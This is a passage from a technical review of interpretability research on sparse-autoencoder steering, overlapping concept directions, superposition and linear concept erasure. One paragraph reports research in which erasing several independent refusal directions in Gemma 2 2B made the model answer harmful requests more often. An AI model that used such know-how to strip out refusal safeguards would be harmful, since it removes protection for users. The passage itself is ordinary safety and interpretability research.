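One feature active on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Steering strongly with it only made the model repeat "school", as if the preceding word were "primary". A feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

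Few of the 6,800 features that Arad and colleagues sampled had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were high mainly in the first half of each model and output scores in the last third, and both were low in the middle layers. Mueller and colleagues trained most of their SAEs on the middle layer, so their features may have been poor choices for steering. The comparison is loose, though, because Arad and colleagues' scores depend on specific words, and a concept such as tense has no single list of words.

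Choosing features by output score makes steering more effective. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, Arad and colleagues kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1. This raised the average score for SAE steering in the larger model from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. The two- to threefold improvement they describe is relative to the lower scores that the benchmark's creators reported. Discarding features also removes the concepts attached to them, so part of the gain may come from averaging over easier concepts.

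Steering can become more effective without becoming more selective. Mueller and colleagues repeated their experiment using gradients to choose the feature with the largest estimated effect on each target's probe. The effects were much larger, but selectivity and independence were slightly lower overall. This counts against the idea that the original features had side effects only because they were detectors. It also makes weak effects on the target an unlikely explanation for the low scores. However, the features were chosen only for their effect on the target, and a search that also penalized effects on other concepts might have done better.

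Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give more evidence that a feature's activity is a poor guide to its effect. In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that a discovery method ranked first barely changed this probability. Removing the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403, although that removal changed the activation only a quarter as much.

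Across four combinations of model and SAE, gradients correctly predicted whether removing a feature would raise or lower the probability of the answer in 91 to 97% of cases. Linear probes were right in only 17 to 35% of cases, while random guesses would be right about half the time. This may be partly because the probes use only the final token's activation, so they predict no change when a feature is active only at earlier tokens, even if removing it affects the answer.

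A feature's effect can also vary with context. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same features from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and compared the changes in the model's next-token scores. Few features changed these scores in a consistent direction. Features related to facts, such as which country a city is in, often had effects that varied along a few directions. Features involved in copying from the prompt or following its rules mostly had scattered effects.

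A feature's effects can vary between prompts even if it isn't entangled with other concepts. For example, a feature that helps the model copy a word should promote a different word in each prompt. But when effects vary, measuring a feature's average selectivity over one set of sentences may not predict its side effects elsewhere.

Hoang and colleagues' experiment also illustrates how widely a concept can be spread. The standard procedure for choosing features that change a city's country selected between 2,828 and 12,900 of the roughly 65,000 features in each SAE. These counts are not comparable with the ten features that were enough to read a simple concept, because there are many possible countries, but they make steering with a single feature look even less promising. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that choosing only the features with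 the highest statistical scores is not the best strategy, and suggests adding related features into which the concept has split.

Some features steer more cleanly than others, and these can partly be identified in advance. Duan steered 300 features in each of four models and measured how consistently each one affected the next-token scores and how many later features it disturbed. Both could partly be predicted from properties such as how close the feature's direction is to those of other features and how often it is active at the same time as them.

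The best predictor differed between models, and so did the benefit of using it. In GPT-2-small, the features predicted to be clean had more consistent effects and disturbed fewer other features relative to the size of their effects. In Llama-3.1-8B, the only benefit was that they disturbed fewer other features, and in Pythia-70M, the only clear benefit was more consistent effects. Predictions were weakest for Gemma-2-2B, one of the two models in Mueller and colleagues' study.

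### Perpendicular directions can still affect each other

Making features perpendicular would not guarantee separate control, because later layers can connect them. Suppose u and v are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and a later layer adds 0.5(u · h)v to the activation h. Adding u to h before that layer does not immediately change the score along v, but after the layer that score is 0.5 higher than it would otherwise have been.

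In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) observed this kind of connection in Gemma 2 2B. They started with the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless prompts, then used gradients to find a perpendicular direction that also controlled refusal. Erasing either direction reduced the cosine similarity between the activations and the other direction in later layers.

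They therefore proposed a stricter condition, called representational independence. Two directions meet it if erasing either one leaves the activation's cosine with the other unchanged at every layer under study. When they added this condition to their search, they found several directions that barely affected one another but still influenced refusal. The more of these directions they erased together, the more often the model answered harmful requests. Erasing four or more had a larger effect than erasing the difference of means alone.

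The connection between the first two directions is not very surprising, since both control refusal. It shows that perpendicular directions can affect each other, but not that directions for unrelated concepts usually do. Representational independence also doesn't guarantee selectivity. The directions that met this condition all changed the same behaviour, so two directions can have overlapping effects on the output even when neither affects the other.

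Perpendicular directions can also give scores that depend on each other statistically, even without any steering. Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, prove this with points spread evenly over a sphere. In three dimensions, a point on a sphere of radius 1 satisfies

x² + y² + z² = 1.

The x and y axes are perpendicular, but y can be anywhere from −1 to 1 when x is 0 and only between −0.44 and 0.44 when x is 0.9. The two scores are uncorrelated, because positive and negative values of y are equally likely for any x. Their Mahalanobis cosine is therefore also zero, so neither kind of cosine would reveal the dependence. Teneggi and Sulam also prove that scores can be independent when their vectors are not perpendicular, as with r and s in the earlier example.

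Transformers impose a constraint similar to the sphere's by rescaling activations to a standard size before most steps of the computation. Rescaling (3, 4) to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). If steering first adds 5 units along the first axis, the activation becomes (8, 4), which rescales to (0.89, 0.45). The second coordinate falls from 0.8 to 0.45 even though the steering was perpendicular to the second axis.

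With thousands of dimensions, a moderate push hardly changes the total length, so rescaling usually has little effect. A very strong push could make the effect substantial, but then the effects of steering two features together would not add up exactly. They did add up exactly in Mueller and colleagues' experiment, so rescaling probably explains little of the side effects there.

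## Why do concept directions overlap?

The overlap is usually explained by models storing more features than they have dimensions. A space with d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions, so some of the features' directions must overlap. Researchers call this superposition. It works because features are sparse, meaning that any one text contains only a few of them. If pottery and tax law rarely come up together, a small overlap between their directions rarely causes an error.

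Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, measured the benefit of superposition in a toy model that compresses many sparse features into a few dimensions and reconstructs them. The toy model represented only the most frequent features when superposition was weak, but all the features when it was strong. With strong superposition, its error was inversely proportional to the number of dimensions across a wide range of feature frequencies. Four families of open language models showed strong superposition and matched the toy model's predictions.

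### How much overlap does crowding force?

The Welch bound gives the least overlap that is possible. For n vectors of length 1 in d dimensions, with n larger than d, the largest absolute cosine between any two is at least

√[(n − d) / (d(n − 1))].

For 100,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, this is

√[95,904 / (4,096 × 99,999)] = 0.015.

Adding more vectors hardly changes the result, because the bound never exceeds 1/√d, which is 0.016 here.

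A model might not find the best arrangement, but even a random one would produce little overlap. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give a standard proof for random vectors whose entries are all 1/√d or −1/√d. The probability that every absolute cosine stays below μ is at least

1 − n² exp(−dμ²/2).

Among 100,000 random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, there is at least a 99.8% chance that no two have a cosine above 0.12. Even with 10¹⁷ random vectors, the cosine between every pair would probably be below 0.2.

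The measured overlaps are too large for crowding alone to explain. The moral foundation directions had a mean cosine of 0.26 in 2,048 dimensions, and some pairs of personality directions had cosines of 0.6 or more.

Crowding would matter more if the activations used only a small part of the space. With 100 effective dimensions, roughly the upper limit Ying and colleagues estimated for their activations, the Welch bound rises to 0.1. Random directions would then often have cosines of 0.2, but a cosine of 0.6 would still be six standard deviations from zero. One would also have to explain why the activations vary along so few directions.

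### Storing features and reading them

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng's main result concerns how many features a model can both store and read linearly. Suppose that at most k features are active in a text, each with a strength of at most 1. If we read a feature by projecting the activation onto its direction, each of the other active features adds an error of at most μ. The total error is then below kμ, so keeping it below ε requires μ = ε/k. Combining this with the formula for random vectors shows that about

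d = 4k² ln(n) / ε²

dimensions are enough.

The estimated number of dimensions needed depends much more on how many features are active at once than on how many are stored. It is about 2,950 for 100,000 features with four active at once and an error below 0.5. Allowing eight active features raises it to about 11,800, while increasing the total to 10 billion features raises it only to about 5,900.

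Garg and colleagues also prove that no other linear method could do much better, because the required number of dimensions grows at least as fast as (k²/log k) × log(n/k). If the features are read non-linearly, it grows only like k × log(n/k). These guarantees cover the worst case. In ordinary text, positive and negative errors would partly cancel, so a model could probably tolerate more active features than the guarantees suggest.

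The result says surprisingly little about the cosines between features. Take nearly perpendicular vectors cᵢ of length 1, add twice a shared vector s of length 1, perpendicular to all of them, and store each feature along

aᵢ = cᵢ + 2s.

Any two of these directions have a cosine of about 4/5 = 0.8, but the output of a reading vector cᵢ is unaffected by s and depends almost only on its own feature. Garg and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that nearly parallel feature directions can still be read separately, with the required number of dimensions growing at the same rate.

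The drawback is that the vectors must be longer. In this example, each aᵢ has a length of 2.24, mostly because of the shared part. Garg and colleagues prove that if the feature and reading vectors all have lengths close to 1, the features must be nearly perpendicular to be read accurately. So a limited number of dimensions allows large cosines between features but doesn't force them.

### Overlap that helps reconstruction

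Most work on superposition treats interference as noise. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show that it can be useful when features occur together. They trained a small network to compress a list of the words in a text and then reconstruct the list. If xⱼ is 1 when word j is present and 0 otherwise, the reconstruction of word i is

x̂ᵢ = ReLU(|wᵢ|² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ).

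Here wᵢ is the vector for word i, bᵢ is a constant, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The first term is the word's own signal, and the sum is interference from the other words in the text.

Suppose "December" and "Christmas" always occurred together. The network could give them perpendicular vectors of length 1 and reconstruct each word from its own vector alone. It could also give both the same vector of length 0.71. Each word would then receive 0.5 from its own vector and 0.5 from the other's, which adds up to 1. The second solution uses one dimension instead of two, and the squared lengths of the vectors add up to 1 instead of 2.

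Training often includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours the second solution. Its disadvantage is that a text with "December" but no "Christmas" gives both words a score of 0.5. A negative constant bᵢ can remove small false scores like this, since ReLU then sets them to zero. Sharing a direction therefore works best for words that usually occur together.

Prieto and colleagues first tested this with 12 artificial features whose correlations formed a cycle, like those between the months of the year. With fewer than six dimensions, the network reproduced the circular structure of the correlations. When 12 features are evenly spaced on a circle, neighbours are 30 degrees apart, so their cosine is 0.87. With six to ten dimensions, the network arranged the features in pairs pointing in opposite directions and used ReLU to remove the negative interference. With 12 dimensions,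 each feature had its own direction, perpendicular to all the others.

They then trained networks on 1.6 million samples from Wikipedia, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Related words, such as verbs, proper names or sports terms, formed clusters in networks with 200 dimensions. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when training included weight decay.

The months formed a circle in a network with 1,000 dimensions, and seasonal words pointed towards the months they occur with, so "December" helped reconstruct "Christmas". In a text that mentions all the months, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancelled out, so they did not cause a false positive.

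The clearest evidence that interference helps comes from words related to the Beatles. The network could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" or a band member's surname when that word was the only input, but in real texts its reconstruction explained more than half of the variance in whether the word was present. For "Beatles" itself, the other words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the texts that contained it.

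Not all words behaved this way. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could still recover the 522 most frequent words even though they were in superposition, while 4,073 others needed a non-linear decoder. Frequency and correlation also affected how long the overlap lasted as the network grew. The months became nearly perpendicular at a size where the Roman numerals still overlapped in an orderly way.

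These networks only reconstruct lists of words, and they use the same vector to store a word and to read it. A language model has to predict text rather than copy it, and it can use different vectors for storing and reading. The experiments show that correlation can produce large overlaps, but they don't show how much of the overlap in a language model is due to correlation.

### Evidence from language models

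*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) links word co-occurrence to the geometry of representations in word embeddings and transformers. The predicted structure persisted after large changes to the co-occurrence statistics, which suggests that it arises from many words collectively. Removing every text that mentions both December and Christmas might therefore not separate their directions, because both words would still occur with others such as "snow" and "gifts".

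Gangloff found a similar link between word statistics and overlap for 97 mathematical structures. Gangloff counted the steps of definition between two structures and measured how strongly texts about one scored on the direction for the other, divided by the score of the other's own texts. In one 7-billion-parameter model, this ratio fell from 0.42 for a structure and a more general one three steps away to 0.26 at five steps. Vectors based only on the words in the same texts showed the same decline, and the decline disappeared after Gangloff removed the part that word statistics explained.

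This is good evidence that overlap between the directions follows shared vocabulary. But Gangloff calculated the word statistics and the concept directions from the same texts, so the statistics may describe those texts better than what the model learned in training.

Two things can also have similar vectors without occurring together. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict the direction from one US city to another, using each pair of cities only once. A linear probe predicted the coordinates of held-out cities from their vectors with an R² of 0.98. The full network was 98% accurate. Keeping only the coordinate directions reduced its accuracy to 93%, while removing them reduced it to 22%. Nearby cities had similar coordinates along these directions because the task required their locations, not because of any correlation in the data.

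### When beliefs about two concepts depend on each other

*Concept Component Analysis* offers another explanation, in which activations represent how probable the model considers each concept. It treats concepts such as tense, topic and sentiment as hidden variables that produce the text, and derives that the final activation is approximately

h ≈ Σᵢ Σᵥ aᵢᵥ log p(concept i has value v | text) + constant.

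Each value of each concept has its own vector, aᵢᵥ. The derivation assumes that the vocabulary's output vectors are varied enough, that the text almost determines the value of every concept, and that learning the next token changes the concepts' probabilities only slightly. The concepts may depend on one another, and their vectors need not be perpendicular.

This account predicts that a difference of means can point partly along a second concept's direction even when the texts are balanced. Suppose a model has learned that 85% of surgeons are men and 91% of nurses are women, as in the biographies Klein used. For simplicity, let the activation contain a times the log-odds of "surgeon" over "nurse", plus b times the log-odds of "man" over "woman", where a and b are perpendicular vectors of length 1.

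Suppose a set of texts describes equal numbers of male and female surgeons and nurses. Each text provides 6 units of log-odds of evidence about occupation and 6 about gender. The model adds its prior to this evidence. Without the evidence about gender, its log-odds for "man" are log(0.85/0.15) = 1.7 for a surgeon and log(0.09/0.91) = −2.3 for a nurse.

The evidence about gender cancels in each average because half of each group are men. The expectations do not cancel, so the average log-odds for "man" still differ by 4.0 between surgeons and nurses. The log-odds for "surgeon" differ by 12. The difference of means is therefore

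12a + 4b,

which has a cosine of 0.32 with the gender direction b. Unlike the mixing caused by correlated training texts for a probe, this lean does not disappear when the labels are balanced.

Even a perfect measurement of the model's log-odds for "surgeon" would depend on gender. Changing a biography from a woman's to a man's would raise the log-odds by about 4, a third of the gap between occupations, because the model treats men as more likely to be surgeons. The entanglement would come from that difference in probability instead of the geometry.

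Klein's results suggest that the effect is smaller in practice, because changing the gender barely moved the average scores of accurate probes trained on balanced biographies. A full biography may give much stronger evidence about occupation than the 6 units assumed here, which would make the effect of gender smaller by comparison. A trained probe can also learn to subtract the effect of gender. Still, the experiment gives little support to the idea that dependent beliefs cause large overlaps.

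*Concept Component Analysis* tested whether an unsupervised method based on its formula could recover individual concepts in Pythia, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models. For 27 concepts, it compared the recovered features with linear probes trained on pairs of texts that differed in only one concept. Features from the best version had average correlations with the probes of about 0.70 to 0.80, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for sparse autoencoders. These results support the method but do not test the prediction about overlap.

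Many sets of concept vectors could also produce the same activations, so choosing among them requires assuming that only a few concepts are active in each text. The cosine between two recovered vectors therefore depends partly on that assumption.

### Steering when concepts overlap

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies how overlap affects steering. It starts from the difference between a prompt's original activation and an activation that leads to a fluent answer expressing the target concept. This difference is a sum of several concept vectors, which need not be perpendicular.

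The difference is the axis of an imaginary cylinder. Each concept vector has a part along the axis and a part perpendicular to it, and the perpendicular parts sum to zero. Gao, Zhang and colleagues summarize the perpendicular parts with a plane. If a steering vector departs from the axis in some directions within this plane, called sensitive sectors, the target concept appears sooner. If it departs in other directions, competing concepts delay or suppress the target concept.

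They prove that one can't reliably find the sensitive sectors from the difference vector and the steering vector when there are more concepts than dimensions. A small example shows why. Let three concepts have the directions

c = (1, 0), p = (0.6, 0.8) and q = (0.6, −0.8).

A difference vector of (1.2, 0) could be 1.2c, or it could be p + q and contain no c. The vector is the same either way, so we can't tell from it which concepts moving further in that direction would strengthen.

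The experiments covered 100 concepts in Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat. Removing more of the steering vector's perpendicular part generally made the target concept appear at a higher steering strength, but kept the text coherent for longer. This fits the hypothesis but is weak evidence for it, because removing part of a vector also shortens it, and a shorter vector would be expected to have a smaller effect under almost any theory.

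The unpredictability also appeared in practice. For pairs of prompts, the similarity between their difference vectors had almost no correlation (−0.034) with how similarly the model responded to steering on those prompts, though noisy measurements could also explain this.

Gao and colleagues explain why the same steering vector can work on one prompt and fail on another, but not why the concepts overlap. For any set of vectors, the components perpendicular to their sum add up to zero, so the cancellation around the axis is not evidence of a special structure in the model.

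### Groups of features that interfere

A list of pairwise cosines can hide how a large set of features is organized. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, describe the whole set with the matrix

F = Σᵢ wᵢwᵢᵀ,

where wᵢ is the vector for feature i. They split the space into the eigenspaces of F, which are perpendicular subspaces where F stretches every vector by the same factor. They then calculate how much of each feature lies in each subspace. Parts of features in different eigenspaces do not interfere.

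Their main example places five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in one plane, and heads and tails point in opposite directions along a line perpendicular to it. A feature's share of a dimension is

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)².

Rock has a length of 1 and cosines of −0.5 with paper and scissors, so its share of a dimension is 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3. Rock, paper and scissors together use two dimensions. Heads and tails each have a share of 1/2, so together they use the third.

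Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues prove that if the features' shares add up to the number of dimensions, each feature lies in a single eigenspace. In 3,200 training runs of a toy model with 1,024 features, the shares came close to this total, though slightly more capacity went unused when features were very sparse. They have not yet verified this condition in language models.

Ivanov and colleagues distinguish two kinds of interference. In incidental interference, unrelated features share dimensions because they rarely occur together. In structural interference, the geometry represents a relation, such as the order of the days of the week. The matrix F can be used to find groups of interfering features but not to tell which kind of interference is present, because a triangle of unrelated features would have the same eigenvalues as a triangle of features for rock, paper and scissors. The toy model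 arranged its features in triangles and other regular shapes even though they were independent.

### Do unrelated features overlap in the same way across models?

If crowding placed unrelated features at random, different models should share overlaps only by chance. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) looked for shared overlaps among SAE features in Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small. They found 459,229 feature pairs that had cosines above 0.4, had descriptions with little similarity, and appeared in similar form in both models. Some of the patterns also carried over to larger models, though not for every kind of feature.

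Two language models looked for a less obvious connection between the features in each pair, such as a shared cause or situation. At least one model found a plausible connection in only 27.7% of the pairs. In another test, a language model compared a high-overlap pair with a low-overlap pair, chosen so that the descriptions within each pair were equally dissimilar. It judged the high-overlap pair to be more closely related 64.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

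Some pairs may be related in ways the judges missed. Neither judge found a connection in one pair involving Beethoven, but Gong and colleagues suggest that texts about the composer may often mention frustration or suffering because of his deafness. Features with unrelated descriptions could still overlap because of correlations in text.

The shared pairs are evidence against purely random crowding, but their large number alone does not show how far the overlap exceeds chance. A single SAE with 32,768 features has about 537 million possible pairs, and the study compared SAEs from many parts of both models. Some pairs would match by chance, particularly because the features only needed roughly similar descriptions.

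### What would tell the explanations apart?

The explanations make different predictions about which concepts should overlap and what should happen in a wider model, one with more dimensions.

| Explanation | Related concepts | Unrelated concepts | In a wider model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crowding | Small overlap, as for any pair | Small overlap that differs between training runs | Typical cosines shrink like 1/√d |
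| Features that occur together | Large positive overlap if they often appear in the same texts | Overlap only if the texts connect them | Overlap may shrink, sooner for some groups than for others |
| Dependent beliefs | The direction for one leans towards the other | No lean if the model considers them independent | The lean remains if the beliefs do |
| Values needed for a task | Overlap if their values are similar | Overlap if they share a relevant value | Overlap may remain |

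Concepts that occur together are not always related in meaning, and vice versa. Correlation explains the overlap between German and capitalization, but random crowding does not. Random crowding also does not explain why sycophantic lies became less like other falsehoods after chat training, since the number of dimensions stayed the same.

Training the same model several times from different random starting points would directly test whether random crowding causes the overlap. If two unrelated concepts had a cosine of 0.3 in one run and −0.1 in another, their overlap would be due to chance in training. If the cosine stayed near 0.3 in every run, the data or the task would be a more likely cause. Comparing two existing models is less conclusive, because their architectures and training texts differ in many ways.

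Wider models would provide a second test of whether random crowding causes the overlap. Doubling the number of dimensions from 2,048 to 4,096 would reduce the typical cosine between random directions from 0.022 to 0.016. If an overlap of 0.26 hardly changed, it would have to come from something other than random crowding. But if the overlap disappeared, that would not prove random crowding was the cause, because the directions for months that Prieto and colleagues studied also became perpendicular when the network had enough room.

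To separate correlated features from dependent beliefs, one could choose surgeons' and nurses' biographies for which the model gives the same average log-odds for "man", instead of balancing only the number of men and women. If the difference of means no longer had a component along the gender direction, the model's gender predictions would explain the overlap. Otherwise, the vectors for occupation and gender would probably overlap themselves.

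## Is the mixing in the model or in the method that found the direction?

When the directions found for two concepts overlap, either the model represents the concepts along overlapping directions, or it represents them separately and the method returns a blend. The measured vector can be the same in both cases. Suppose the direction found for concept A has a cosine of 0.62 with b, the direction for concept B. The model may represent A along a vector that leans towards b. Or it may represent A along a vector a at right angles to b, and the method may return a + 0.8b because B was more common in the texts with A than in those without it.

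Balanced texts can distinguish mixing in the model from mixing caused by the method, because they remove only the latter. Klein's results suggest both causes, since balancing removed most of the probes' response to the nuisance variable, but the directions for food and service still overlapped heavily.

A lean in the model doesn't make two concepts inseparable, since overlapping directions can still have separate reading and steering vectors. They are inseparable only if the model writes both along the same vector:

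h = (x + y)·a.

No vector can then read or change A alone. A probe for A would still look fairly good. If each concept appears in half of the texts, independently of the other, the score x + y has an AUROC of 0.875 for A. Among texts that contain exactly one of the two concepts, every score is 1, so the AUROC is 0.5.

A single vector that tracks A but not B on new texts shows that a model does not mix the two concepts in this strict sense. Failing to find one is weaker evidence that the model does mix them, because a better method might succeed. The neurons that link refusal with evaluation awareness in QwQ-32B suggest some mixing in the model, though other neurons may write each concept separately.

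### Different vectors with the same effect

Steering experiments often can't settle the question, because many different vectors can have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a short proof. For a small push αv, the change in the model's next-token scores is approximately αJv, where the matrix J describes how sensitive each score is to each part of the activation. If a vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then

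J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv.

Adding any multiple of v₀ to the steering vector v does not change its effect on the model. The steering vector is therefore non-identifiable, meaning the model's behaviour does not determine it.

This affects measurements of overlap. Suppose that activations have three coordinates and the third has no effect on later layers. Steering with (1, 0, 0) then has the same effect as steering with (1, 0, 5). But if the direction for a second concept is (0, 0, 1), its cosine similarity is 0 with the first vector and 0.98 with the second. Two researchers studying the same behaviour could therefore report no overlap or almost complete overlap, depending on which vector each of them found.

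The proof doesn't show how large this freedom is in a real model. The matrix J changes with the prompt, so v₀ would need to have no effect on any prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the size of the ignored space from the activations for 200 prompts, which varied noticeably along only 57 to 139 dimensions. But 200 activations can't vary along more than 199 dimensions in any model. And a direction along which activations rarely vary may still have a large effect when someone pushes along it. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether the directions with little variation are the same as the directions with no effect.

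They also tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with five traits, such as formality and politeness. For each trait, they computed a difference of means v from 50 pairs of prompts, then steered with v alone and with v plus a random perpendicular vector of length 1. Classifiers rated the resulting texts. On average, the ratings differed by 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, both below 0.2, the conventional threshold for a negligible difference. They also compared v with the direction of greatest variation in the same activations. The cosine between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the ratings never differed by more than about 0.25 standard deviations.

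These results are weaker than they look. If v had a length of 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 would turn it by only 6 degrees. The two sentiment vectors in Llama were 123 degrees apart, so one would expect them to have partly opposite effects. Similar ratings could mean that neither vector changed the sentiment much.

In a further test, adding a vector perpendicular to v and of the same length moved Qwen's next-token scores 85 to 105% as far as v had, and Llama's 54 to 84% as far. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasize that replacing v with a random vector of the same length moved the scores even further. But that replacement changes the activation by √2 times the length of v, so if all perpendicular vectors had similar effects, one would expect a ratio of 1/√2 = 0.71. The ratios for Qwen were 0.67 to 0.73.

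The perpendicular vectors therefore changed the output considerably, even if the trait classifiers would not have detected the change. Two vectors can produce equally formal text and still have different side effects, so a vector that changes the target trait does not necessarily represent only that trait.

Jacob G-W (2024), in *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, started with a vector that made a small Qwen model with 2,048 dimensions answer in code. An optimizer then searched for further vectors that had the same effect on a later layer but were perpendicular to all the earlier ones. More than 800 of them made the model write code.

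A single code direction could explain much of this. The squared cosines between any one direction and a set of perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1, so if 800 perpendicular vectors all have the same cosine with the code direction, that cosine can't exceed 1/√800 ≈ 0.035. The new vectors were about three times as long as the original, which partly makes up for the small cosine, and they stopped working when shortened to the original length. Averages of several vectors also produced code after rescaling, as expected if the vectors shared a component.

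If this explanation is right, at least 99.8% of a typical vector's squared length is unrelated to code. The layers in between may instead turn many unrelated inputs into the same output. Under either explanation, the 800 perpendicular vectors don't show that the model has 800 separate representations of code.

Looking at activations instead of behaviour does not remove the ambiguity, since many sets of concept vectors can also produce the same activations.

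### Erasing one concept to see what happens to another

If a model stores A and B apart, it should be possible to erase A without damaging B. The simplest method is to subtract the part of the activation that lies along a:

h′ = h − [(a · h) / (a · a)] a.

Take a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), whose cosine is 0.6. Applying the formula to b gives

b′ = (0.6, 0.8) − 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8).

Erasing a reduces the squared length of b from 1 to 0.64, a loss of 36%. In general, the share deleted is the square of the cosine between a and b, so it would be 90% at a cosine of 0.95. After the erasure, b is still readable, but its signal is weaker relative to any noise.

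It might seem better to erase the direction of an accurate probe. The probe r = (1, −0.75) reads A exactly from h = x·a + y·b, but erasing its direction leaves

h′ = (0.6x + y)·b.

A is still there, now blended with B. This is why iterative nullspace projection, an older erasure method, needs many rounds. In each round, it trains a classifier for the concept, erases the classifier's directions and starts again on what remains. In this two-dimensional example, a second round would delete everything, including B.

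Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, measured this damage in BERT by erasing each word's part of speech. After 20 rounds, iterative nullspace projection had removed 360 of the 768 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common tag. LEACE, the method they introduce, removed only 17 dimensions.

LEACE relies on a theorem that they prove. No linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if, and only if, every group has the same average activation. LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. For a concept with two values, its formula reduces to

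h′ = h − s · [sᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / (sᵀΣ⁻¹s).

Here μ is the average activation, Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and s, which is parallel to the difference of means, is their covariance with the concept label. The method measures the concept with a probe, Σ⁻¹s, but subtracts along the difference of means. If A and B vary independently in the example, it measures with r and subtracts along a. The result is y·b, apart from a constant, so B keeps its full length. The 36% loss therefore came from the erasure method, not from the overlap itself.

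The choice of method also changed conclusions about real models. In BERT, erasing part of speech affected word prediction most at layer 6 with iterative nullspace projection, but at layer 11 with LEACE. In another experiment, Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech at every layer of LLaMA-7B. The model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with an older method that ignores correlations between the dimensions. Erasing random directions left the error at 0.69. Someone who used only the older method would have greatly overestimated how much the model depends on part of speech.

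They also erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. A classifier's accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, which is good evidence that the two concepts are largely separable for this purpose. The average gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognized their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084.

However, when Belrose and colleagues trained a new profession classifier on the erased activations, the gap rose again to 0.158. Linear erasure had made the average activations for men and women equal, but activations could still differ between men and women in the same profession.

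### Why erasure fails when concepts are correlated

Such leftovers are unavoidable for some pairs of concepts. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that if concepts A and B are correlated in the data, linearly erasing A either removes all the linear signal for B or leaves A linearly readable among texts with the same value of B.

Erasing concept A from a model's activations can also remove the linear signal for a correlated concept B. Suppose that B is present in 80% of the texts with A and 20% of the rest. Take any linear score on the erased activations, and suppose that A makes no difference to its average once B is fixed. Let the average be m₁ with B and m₀ without it. Texts with A then average 0.8m₁ + 0.2m₀, and the others average 0.2m₁ + 0.8m₀. Successful erasure of A makes these two averages equal, which is possible only if m₁ = m₀, so the score carries no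 linear signal for B.

LEACE shows what can remain. With this correlation, and with no noise, it reduces the activation to

h′ = (y − 0.6x)·b

plus a constant. The average of y − 0.6x is 0.2 both with and without A, so a linear classifier for A finds nothing across all the texts. But among texts with B, the score is 0.4 if A is present and 1 if it is absent, which reveals A perfectly. A test that looked only at the overall accuracy would miss this.

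He and colleagues observed the effect in image models, using 85 pairs of facial attributes and a set of chest X-rays. In the X-rays, the presence of a chest tube correlates strongly with the diagnosis of a collapsed lung. After LEACE, a classifier for the tube did worse than guessing from the diagnosis, so the erasure appeared to have worked, but the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Their own variant equalizes the averages separately within each diagnosis. It recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that LEACE had lost, and left a similar amount of information about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. It does not hide what can be inferred about the tube from the diagnosis itself.

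Another approach explicitly protects the second concept. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) describes a projection that erases one concept but keeps the covariance between the activations and a second label. The projection tended to preserve accuracy better than earlier methods when the concept and the label were strongly correlated, including on the biographies. He and colleagues' theorem implies that it must leave some of the erased concept readable within each group.

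These results limit what erasure can show about a model. If erasing gender from unbalanced biographies makes profession harder to predict, the correlation between gender and profession in those texts could be the only cause. Erasure is more informative on texts where the two concepts vary independently, because the theorem doesn't force a trade-off there.

### Removing noise from a direction

A sparse autoencoder offers another way to clean up a blended direction, since it splits the activation into features before anyone computes a difference of means. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, select the k features that best distinguish texts with the concept from texts without it. They multiply these features' activations by a factor m, between 10 and 100, rebuild the activations and recompute the direction.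 For the difference of means d, this gives

d′ = d + (m − 1) Σⱼ Δⱼwⱼ,

where the sum covers the selected features, Δⱼ is the difference in feature j's average activation between the two groups, and wⱼ is its vector.

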